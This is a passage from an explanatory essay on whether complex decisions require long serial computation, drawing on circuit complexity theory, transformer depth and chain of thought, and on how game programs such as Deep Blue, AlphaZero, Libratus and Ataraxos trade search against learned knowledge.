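The last argument is that repetition removes any fixed limit on complexity. A circuit that makes one yes-or-no decision and then runs again can build a chain as long as the problem requires, just as a computer program can repeat a simple instruction any number of times. Herd and colleagues contrast this with parallel methods, which are faster but more prone to interference.

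Repeating the process can produce longer plans, but errors build up along the chain. In Herd and colleagues' model, the stage of the Predictor that forecasts a plan's result was right 94.5% of the time. If a system chained ten such forecasts and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 57% of the time. For twenty forecasts, the figure would be about 32%. The Actor might catch some errors by rejecting bad steps, but the published model makes only a single choice, so this is untested. Herd and colleagues leave for future work whether a series of simple choices can add up to the most complex human planning.

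The argument also does not depend on what each step contains. A step might evaluate one plan, compare fifty, or do something no person would recognise as considering a plan, and the chain could still be as long as the problem needs.

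## The case that serial steps are needed but human organisation is not

If a long chain of steps is useful whatever each step contains, complex decisions may need only the chain. Liu and colleagues defend a version of this view, the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. It holds that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They draw on complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size.

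### Two rules for a row of cells

One of their examples is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that changes in steps. Under Rule 110, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. In all other cases it is 0. The table starts with a single 1 and treats everything beyond the edges as 0.

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
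| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |
| 6 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |

At step 3, for example, the seventh cell becomes 0 because it and both its neighbours were 1 at step 2. Eight people could update the eight cells at the same time, but nobody could start a step until the people on either side had finished the previous step.

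A different rule makes a cell 1 exactly when it and its right-hand neighbour differ. This rule has a shortcut, though it would seem just as sequential to anyone filling in the rows by hand. After four steps, a cell is 1 exactly when it and the cell four places to its right differed at the start. The same pattern holds for 8, 16 or any other power of two, so six jumps (512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8) reach step 1,000.

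Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 110, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every program.

A price war can resemble either rule. If each firm always cuts 5% off the other's last price, the price after fifty cuts is the starting price times 0.95^50. There may be no such formula if each response depends on the firm's stock, its cash and its guess about the rival.

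### Circuits and the class TC

Liu and colleagues use circuits to make the difference between these rules exact. A circuit takes a question written as n zeros and ones and passes it through gates that each output 0 or 1. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs. The circuit answers yes or no, but several answers can represent other choices, as three yes-or-no answers can pick one option out of eight.

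For a whole number i, a problem belongs to the class TC^i if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and with a depth of at most a constant times (log n)^i. For TC^0, usually written TC0, the depth is therefore a constant that does not grow with the problem at all. TC is the union of all these classes. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in a polynomial number of steps. The classes are nested:

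TC0 ⊆ TC1 ⊆ TC2 ⊆ … ⊆ TC ⊆ P

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. The table gives rough depths for an input of a million items, ignoring constants.

| Class | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Fixed | Checking a list for duplicates |
| TC1 | 20 | Tracking five cups through a series of shuffles |
| TC2 | 400 | Ordering tasks so that each follows those it depends on |
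| Outside TC, on the usual belief | More than any fixed power of log n | Predicting Rule 110 |

A circuit can check for duplicates by comparing every pair of items at once, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million items but very little depth. Tracking the shuffled cups takes more depth. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups, and any two rearrangements in a row have the same effect as one of the 120. A circuit can therefore combine 16 shuffles in pairs into 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, in four rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round.

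Calling a problem "inherently serial" doesn't rule out every reduction in depth. A problem that needed a depth of √n would still be outside TC, but a million items would take a depth of 1,000 instead of a million.

According to the hypothesis, four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting systems like Rule 110, predicting the motion of many bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The argument for moving bodies is that billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can act as logic gates, so a general shortcut for predicting their motion would also be a shortcut for running any computer program.

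The case for mathematical questions is less convincing. Liu and colleagues point out that the steps in school word problems depend on one another like gates in a circuit, and that evaluating circuits of any size is among the hardest problems in P to parallelise. But the problems they cite usually take two to eight steps, which a network of modest depth could do in one pass. Experiments are needed to determine whether the problems people care about are deep enough to strain a large model.

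How much serial work remains also depends on what information a system has already stored. Liu and colleagues make this point about video. A program that records every object's position and speed can work out the next moment with little computation. If it loses track of an object that has gone out of view, it has to replay events from the last reliable sighting. Similarly, a manager who has followed a rival's cash reserves all year needs one update a week, while a newcomer with only the price records has to reconstruct the whole year.

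### One pass through a transformer

Developers can choose how many layers a transformer has, but that number then stays the same whether the text is ten words long or ten thousand. In each layer, the model multiplies, adds and compares numbers from many tokens at once, and circuits with majority gates can do all of this in a fixed depth. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this to prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the model's numbers have limited precision.

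A model can get around this limit by writing. Liu and colleagues consider a model with 96 layers and count each layer as one step. The model can read 32,768 tokens in 96 steps because it processes them together. Writing that many tokens takes 96 steps for each one, or 3,145,728 in total.

A model that has to give row 1,000 of Rule 110 in a single pass must fit a thousand rounds of updates into its layers. If it writes out every row instead, each new cell depends on just three cells in the row above, which a shallow network can handle. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues generalised the idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit of about T gates, however deep, by writing the output of one gate at a time.

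What a transformer can compute depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that, for an input of length n, writing a number of tokens proportional to log n adds little to what it can do. A number proportional to n lets it track the cups, and a number polynomial in n lets it solve exactly the problems in P. Recurrence, which repeats a block of layers, also adds depth without producing any text. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that about log n repetitions are enough to track the cups.

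These proofs establish only that suitable weights exist. They do not guarantee that training will find those weights or that a model will write down the steps it needs.

Older language models, called recurrent neural networks, had this kind of depth built in. They read one token at a time and updated an internal state after each, so a 96-layer network reading n tokens took 96n steps. Transformers replaced them largely because parallel reading makes training much faster. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a state forward, but their designers made it change linearly so that a computer could skip ahead, as it can with the second of the two cell rules. The main families of these models cannot track the cups in one pass either if, as is usually believed, TC0 is smaller than TC1.

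### Many steps but little depth

A process can have many steps in sequence and still add little depth. Diffusion models for image generation start with random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. Although each step uses the result of the one before, Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process is not serial. If a diffusion model can solve a problem with high probability, and each of its steps is a pass through a network in TC0, then the problem is also in TC0, even if the model may take infinitely many steps.

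The proof uses an earlier result by Gen Li and Yuling Yan, which shows that the error from taking T separate steps is roughly proportional to d/T, where d measures how many independent ways the output can vary. If d stays the same as the problems get larger, some fixed number of steps gives the right answer more than half the time. Each step is a pass of fixed depth, so the total depth is fixed too. Running many copies side by side and taking a majority vote then removes most of the randomness. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. With enough copies, some single choice of random numbers gives the right answer for every input of a given length, although finding it could take exponentially long.

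The theorem fits what researchers have observed. Image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and an early diffusion language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the theorem covers only models that approximate the correct denoising well enough, and only outputs whose variety does not grow with the size of the problem. It may not cover a diffusion model that writes out a long plan. It may also not cover a badly trained model, because a network that isn't really removing noise could in principle use the same steps to run any program.

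The result matters for theories of human thought because a network settling into an attractor also gradually improves a whole pattern. The theorem does not cover such networks, but it is a reason not to treat the number of small adjustments as a measure of how much reasoning has occurred.

### A choice that resists shortcuts

The theorem closest to strategic cognition concerns decisions. Its formal version uses circuits, but a choice between two projects has the same structure.

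The first project has k stages in a line, and all of them will succeed. The second has a network of stages of two alternating kinds. One kind succeeds if any stage feeding it succeeds, and the other only if every stage feeding it does. Each project pays an amount equal to the depth of its deepest successful stage, so the first pays k. Nothing is hidden or random, and there is no rival. The firm only has to work out the depth of the deepest successful stage in the second project.

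Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to solve in parallel, in the sense that if any one of them is in TC, so is everything in P. Liu and colleagues use this result to prove that, if TC is smaller than P, every parallel decision rule has some pair of projects on which it earns less than 1% of what it could have earned. The same is true for any smaller fraction.

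The proof uses the decision rule to measure the tangled project's depth. Suppose a parallel rule always made nearly the best choice. Someone could use it to compare the tangled project with simple projects of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more stages, running all the comparisons at the same time. If the rule preferred the tangled project to the four-stage project but not to the eight-stage one, the tangled project's depth would be roughly four to eight. That would be a parallel method of estimating the depth, which the 1988 result rules out unless TC equals P.

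So a firm can't always avoid serial work by accepting an approximate answer. But Liu and colleagues designed these projects for the proof, and a real market may contain nothing like them. They conjecture, though, that the difficulty is fairly common, because other problems, including some forms of linear programming, are also P-complete to approximate.

They also cite experiments in which depth seems to matter in practice. A network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although the second had roughly a hundred times as many weights. On four sets of mathematics problems, a language model did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a vote among several shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens. Voting is a weak form of parallel reasoning, though, because the chains can't use one another's partial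 results. Better parallel methods might narrow the gap.

### Block's machine and the price of avoiding depth

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply for every course an hour's conversation could take. A judge types a remark, and the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass as intelligent, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking. His argument was about what the word "intelligent" means, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

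The machine reduces its depth by growing larger, much as the small firm could by storing an answer for every situation, but it soon becomes impossibly large. If the rival sets one of ten prices each week, a table covering every possible year of prices would need 10^52 entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

A program can compromise between reasoning through every step and storing every answer. Under Rule 110, a cell's value k steps from now depends on 2k + 1 cells in the present row. A table that lists the result for every combination of those cells lets the program advance a cell k steps in one lookup.

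| Steps per lookup | Cells consulted | Entries in the table | Lookups to reach step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 21 | About 2 million | 100 |
| 100 | 201 | About 3 × 10^60 | 10 |

An ordinary laptop could hold the second table, which would cut the number of lookups by a factor of ten, but no computer could hold the third. Although the memory needed eventually becomes impossibly large, a system can therefore save some depth with a modest amount. A large network trained on many similar problems may have learned shortcuts of this kind.

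Someone still has to fill in the table, and for Rule 110 that means running the rule. The definition of TC accounts for this earlier work by requiring that a simple procedure be able to build the circuits. Otherwise a small, shallow circuit could contain the results of an enormous search. Liu and colleagues recognise that learning offers a way around their decision theorem, because a long serial training process may discover a good policy, which a designer can then compress into a network that decides in a few steps. Training is serial because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the last. A system that makes a good strategic decision in a single pass may therefore have needed a long chain of steps months earlier, during training.

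### What the argument takes for granted

The results about inherently serial problems depend on the belief that TC is smaller than P, which no published proof has settled as of early December 2026. The nearest recent progress concerns the number of gates in a circuit, not their depth. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an OpenAI model proved the first lower bound for general circuits that grows faster than the size of the input, as part of a paper on multiplying matrices. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)^a gates, where a is some positive constant. The bound applies to checking a list for duplicates, which takes very little depth, so it does not help to separate TC from P.

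The main evidence that P-complete problems have no fast parallel method is that decades of research have failed to find one. But expert opinion on such unproven claims looks less reliable than it did a year ago. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies relied. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that one of the hypothesis's two originators told AFP he was surprised, while the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, felt vindicated.

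Particular problems can also turn out to be more parallel than anyone had shown. *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described one such result in June 2026 (NC is another name for TC). The problem is to pair everyone in one group with a willing partner in another. Researchers had known since the 1980s how to solve it quickly in parallel using random numbers, and five authors have now shown how to do so without them.

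In algebra, the counterpart of the belief is false. Leslie Valiant and three colleagues proved in 1983 that any small circuit that computes a polynomial of moderate degree by adding and multiplying can be made shallow without becoming much larger. In 1979, Valiant had made a related conjecture that some polynomials have no small circuits at all. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic has published a proof of this conjecture by Claude, and that the proof passed a computer's step-by-step checks. That result concerns how much work a computation needs, so it too leaves the question about TC open.

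Even if TC is smaller than P, the theorems describe the hardest cases. A row of zeros under Rule 110 stays all zeros for ever, so anyone can predict its millionth step. A market in which the rival always matches the lowest price is almost as easy to predict. Real decisions lie somewhere between these easy cases and the hard ones mathematicians construct, and nobody has measured where most of them fall.

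A decision-maker can often also answer an easier question instead. The small firm may not need to know the price in week forty if it can tell that a price war would outlast its cash. Designers of learning programs do something similar when they have a program look a limited number of steps ahead and estimate the rest. This works for some problems but would fail for the tangled projects.

Many strategic problems are also harder than P, and the main obstacle to solving them is the total amount of work. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins at chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the board's size. No computer could finish such a calculation on a large board, whether it worked in series or in parallel. Exactly how long hard problems take is less certain than it was, because the method that disproved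 the exponential time hypothesis solves 3-SAT, a logic problem, in less than exponential time. But as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, the time is still more than polynomial. People and machines both have to rely on approximation for games this hard.

### What can supply the steps

The definition of TC covers the number of gates and their depth, but not what the gates represent. Rule 110 shows how little a long computation requires. It can run any program with a rule of eight entries and a row of identical cells, none of which proposes or judges plans.

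Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, argues more broadly that a system can carry out any computation if it can repeatedly update its current state and look up its earlier states without error. A unit that only tests whether a number exceeds zero can do very little alone. With a memory for the running total, it can count, and with counting and enough memory, a designer can build a general-purpose computer. The proof adapts classic results about simple computers and assumes perfect memory and unlimited time. It therefore supports the claim that the type of unit doesn't matter in principle, but it can't show that a given type would be fast enough to be useful.

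Attractors are one way to provide reliable memory, because a network that returns to a stable pattern corrects small errors. One common kind of computer memory cell works similarly, as a circuit with two stable states. But each cell holds a single bit, and a computer can store a plan across thousands of cells without settling into the whole plan as a single pattern. Written text and the internal state of a recurrent network also work as memory.

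A program that reasons in long chains of steps does not have to follow only one chain at a time. It could carry ten thousand unfinished plans through a thousand dependent steps, dropping some and combining others at each step, if it had enough memory to keep them separate.

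## The case from games that other methods suffice

For decades, chess programs have kept track of large numbers of unfinished plans at once, and the best now beat every human player. This record is the main support for the view that search and amortised computation are enough for strategic thinking. Games suit the argument because the opponent is trying to win and the score is hard to dispute. The programs also differ from one another almost as much as they differ from people.

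### What a chess master examines

In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. On average, the twelve masters among them took 11 minutes, mentioned about 58 positions, and looked 5 plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one side. They considered only 3.2 first moves but followed about nine lines of play, so they examined each candidate about three times. Following one line at a time in this way is close to how humans organise their search.

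Players rated one or two classes below the masters mentioned just as many positions but tended to choose worse moves. One of these groups considered twice as many first moves as the masters. Part of a master's skill therefore seems to be recognising which moves deserve thought. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes the usual explanation, that experts have stored typical groups of pieces in long-term memory, along with the moves that suit them. On this account, masters rely on amortised computation too.

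Masters search more when they need to. Campitelli and Gobet gave strong masters very complex positions and found that they sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, found that today's players search substantially faster than those in earlier studies, though their results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Players who think aloud probably also leave out some quick thoughts. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's speed at about two positions a second. At that rate, he would examine some 1,300 in 11 minutes. By any of these estimates, a master examines between dozens and a few thousand positions before moving.

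### Deep Blue's search

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine examined 126 million positions a second on average during the match. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built for chess. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and passed the positions they reached to the chips. The chips searched the last few moves and scored the final positions using about 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces and king safety. The program then worked back from these scores to choose its move.

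Even at that speed, Deep Blue would have needed more than 130 years to examine every sequence of 12 plies, since there are about 5 × 10^17 of them if each player has 30 legal moves. Chess programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found that one move wins at least a pawn. It starts on a second move and finds a reply that wins a bishop for the opponent. It can then drop the second move without looking at any other reply, because that reply already makes it worse than the first. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how much work this saves. If the program always tries the best moves first, the 12-ply search has to evaluate only about 1.5 billion final positions.

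Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to search every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies. It searched much further along lines in which one side kept forcing the other's reply. The designers gave up about two plies of the general search to allow this, because they knew that strong players calculate some lines far deeper than any uniform search can reach. The search was therefore exhaustive only for the first dozen plies, where the program didn't need to recognise a promising move before examining it.

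### AlphaZero's guided search

DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the best conventional program and still beat it. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, based on how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the game's result.

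The search consists of many simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows one path through the tree until it reaches a position the program hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move on the path. To choose which path to follow, AlphaZero favours moves that have a high average so far, that the network considers promising and that it has seldom tried. A simplified version of the rule gives each move the score

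Q + P√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves.

Suppose that after nine simulations, move A has P = 0.6, eight tries and an average of 0.50, while move B has P = 0.3, one try and an average of 0.40. A scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 and B scores 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the next simulation tries B although its average is lower. If B's average stays at 0.40, the program tries B twice in a row before going back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

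AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, running 800 simulations to choose each move. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results and its estimates of the outcome closer to the actual outcomes. This gradually improved the network, which in turn improved later searches. Training for chess took 44 million games and about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the games.

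AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. It also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. These figures exaggerate the saving in total computation, because AlphaZero does much more arithmetic for each position and ran on different hardware. But they show that judging each position better can make up for examining far fewer.

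In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, an earlier version of the paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the errors in its many estimates tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search instead takes the best or worst score at each turn, so a single large error can travel all the way up the tree.

### Chess without search

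In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed the search altogether. They took 10 million games between people and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict the scores. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does not search through the opponent's replies, although the network may represent some of them internally.

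In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, finding every move of each solution. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles started from positions in the training data.

| Player | Positions examined | Stored knowledge | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
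| Master in Gobet's experiment | About 58 in 11 minutes | Patterns learned over years of play | Rating of 2200 to 2450 |
| Deep Blue | 126 million a second | About 8,000 features designed by people | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 a second | Network trained on 44 million games; 27.6 million weights in the version Ruoss and colleagues tested | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
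| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | One run for each legal move, no replies | 270 million weights | 2895 in fast games against people |

The last result needs some qualification, because fast games leave people little time to deliberate and so test their recognition more than their planning. The transformer's rating was also only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings among people and among programs may not be comparable, that people often resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

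The program also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it could switch from one winning plan to another on each turn and make no progress, because it kept no record of its plan. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked more than 99% likely to win. This weakness matters because strategic thinking involves carrying out a plan as well as choosing good individual moves.

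Results from other networks support the main finding. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's design. The network won all five games against a player rated above 2100, using one forward pass per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a related network correctly evaluating a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Such positions are difficult for conventional search because no line of play reaches a clear result.

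Chess programs also play differently from people. Cerioli and Lee (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, measured how many pieces attack or defend one another during a game. The best programs maintain positions with many of these connections for much longer than grandmasters do, while people systematically limit the complexity they face.

### Learning to bluff from regret

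In chess, both players can see the whole board. But the small firm doesn't know its rival's costs, and a poker player doesn't know the other players' cards. A player who always does the same thing in such a game gives away information, so good strategies usually mix actions at random, in proportions that are hard to find.

One method, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, is called regret matching. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. Suppose the program plays rock, the opponent plays paper, and the program loses its dollar. The regret for each action is what that action would have earned minus what the program actually earned:

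- Rock: −1 − (−1) = 0
- Paper: 0 − (−1) = 1
- Scissors: 1 − (−1) = 2

The regrets add up to 3. The program divides each regret by this total to get its next probabilities, which are 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. It keeps adding new regrets to the old ones. The table continues the example for two more losses.

| Program plays | Opponent plays | New regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Total regrets | Next probabilities |
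|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The third line happens to give the ideal mixture, but the next round will probably change it. An action's total can also fall below zero, and the program then gives that action no probability until its total rises above zero again.

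An opponent who knew the method could work out the program's next probabilities and take advantage of them. Designers therefore have the program play against a copy of itself and use the average of all the mixtures it has played. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the upper bound on average regret to a tenth.

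The same procedure would solve the startup's choice between a luxury and an affordable product. Regret matching adds up what each product would have earned and, unlike the language model in that example, does not consider what the incumbent expects. Over many rounds, its average strategy approaches choosing luxury 60% of the time.

Poker requires many decisions in each hand. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended the idea to such games with counterfactual regret minimisation. The program keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can distinguish, based on the player's own cards and the betting so far. It weights each regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation.

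These sums lead the program to bluff. Suppose a player bets $100 when the pot already holds $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. If the program bluffs more often than that, the copy playing the opponent builds up regret for folding and starts to call. The bluffs then lose money, and the program bluffs less, without either copy modeling what the other is thinking.

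### Poker and Stratego

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used regret minimisation in Libratus, a program that played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus first computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game. During each hand, it worked out the remaining play in more detail, and overnight it filled gaps that its opponents had found. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days and won an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands.

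Their next program, Pluribus, played against five professionals at once. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes it among cases where programs have overtaken human experts. Over 10,000 hands in 2019, Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, after a statistical correction for luck. It succeeded even though average strategies are no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium when there are more than two players. Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server.

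Poker has relatively little hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that an opponent in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. The methods used for poker become impractical at that scale because the computation they require grows with the number of hidden possibilities.

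*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that does not use search. In games like Stratego, ordinary self-play can cycle, as it would in rock-paper-scissors if one version learned to beat rock with paper and the next learned to beat paper with scissors. DeepNash's training penalizes moving away from a reference strategy, which makes learning settle down. It then uses the resulting strategy as the new reference and repeats the process. The program won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it reached third place among Gravon's players and won nearly every match against other Stratego programs.

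Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos then played well above this level. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, it won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which didn't adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses 8 pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three leading players.

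Ataraxos also brought search back. One network suggests moves and estimates results, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before moving, the program draws many possible arrangements of those pieces from the second network and plays out its candidate moves in them. It raises the probability of moves that did well, then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. In the series against Niemeijer, it used 1,000 simulated continuations of 40 plies each and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

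Search isn't always necessary when information is hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain self-play to train a transformer for a real-time war game in which players can't see the whole map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

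### An exchange rate between search and training

Game programs can reach the same strength of play with different mixtures of search and stored knowledge. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9-by-9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

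Whether it is worth training more in order to search less depends on how many decisions the program will make. If training costs T and one decision costs D, then ten times as much training costs an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of D on every decision. The extra training pays for itself after about 9.6 × T/D decisions, or about 9.6 million if training costs as much as a million decisions. Heavy training therefore makes sense for a company whose program makes decisions for millions of customers, while search makes more sense for someone who faces a problem only once.

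Ruoss and colleagues' tournament shows how much search still adds in chess. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as many game points as the weaker. Their own transformer had a rating of 2299 without search.

| Program | Network chooses the move directly | Network evaluates the position after each move | With 400 simulations |
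|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's network is rated 2418 without search, nearly equal to AlphaZero's 2470 with search, so a better network can replace hundreds of simulations. But search improved both networks by more than 400 points, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger transformer would catch up with Stockfish. The exchange rate from Hex also may not hold for other games, because it was measured on a small board and over a limited range of amounts of compute.

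Even unguided search can make a player measurably stronger. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language models that carry out tasks, uses independent attempts as a standard of comparison. If one player makes ten attempts at a problem and an equally able player makes one, the first player's best attempt will beat the second's ten times out of eleven. Those odds of 10 to 1 correspond to exactly 400 Elo points, and each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400. Strength can grow this way without any attempt depending on another, but only if the player can recognise its best attempt, which is often the hard part.

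Neither a search program nor a trained network has to work through one settled thought at a time. A search program keeps scores for many moves and can explore them together. A trained network may choose a move without forming and rejecting candidates.

### Whether search is serial thought in disguise

Defenders of human-style deliberation can reply that search also proceeds in steps. AlphaZero's search looks especially like human deliberation, since the program uses its network to select a promising move, follows that move to a new position, and uses the network to evaluate the result. Silver and colleagues call it "arguably a more humanlike approach" than conventional search.

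The reply is right that some steps in a search depend on the results of earlier ones. Each of AlphaZero's simulations uses averages updated by earlier simulations, and alpha-beta pruning needs the result of one branch before it can skip another. Deep Blue's chips could together examine about a billion positions a second, but the system averaged 126 million. Part of the shortfall probably came from chips waiting for work that depended on other results.

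But much of this dependence exists to save work. A program could search all 5 × 10^17 sequences of 12 plies with very little serial depth if it had a processor for each one. Comparing 30 scores in pairs takes five rounds, so passing the scores back through 12 plies would take only 60 rounds, plus the steps needed to set up and score the positions. Pruning makes the chain longer but reduces the number of positions examined by a factor of hundreds of millions. Ataraxos uses a practical compromise. A thousand continuations of 40 plies contain 40,000 simulated moves, but the continuations don't depend on one another, so the longest chain of simulated moves is 40.

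A network that plays without search still computes in serial steps, layer by layer. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller transformers with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 55% of the puzzles and the four-layer network 41%, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. Some depth was clearly useful, but more than eight layers added little.

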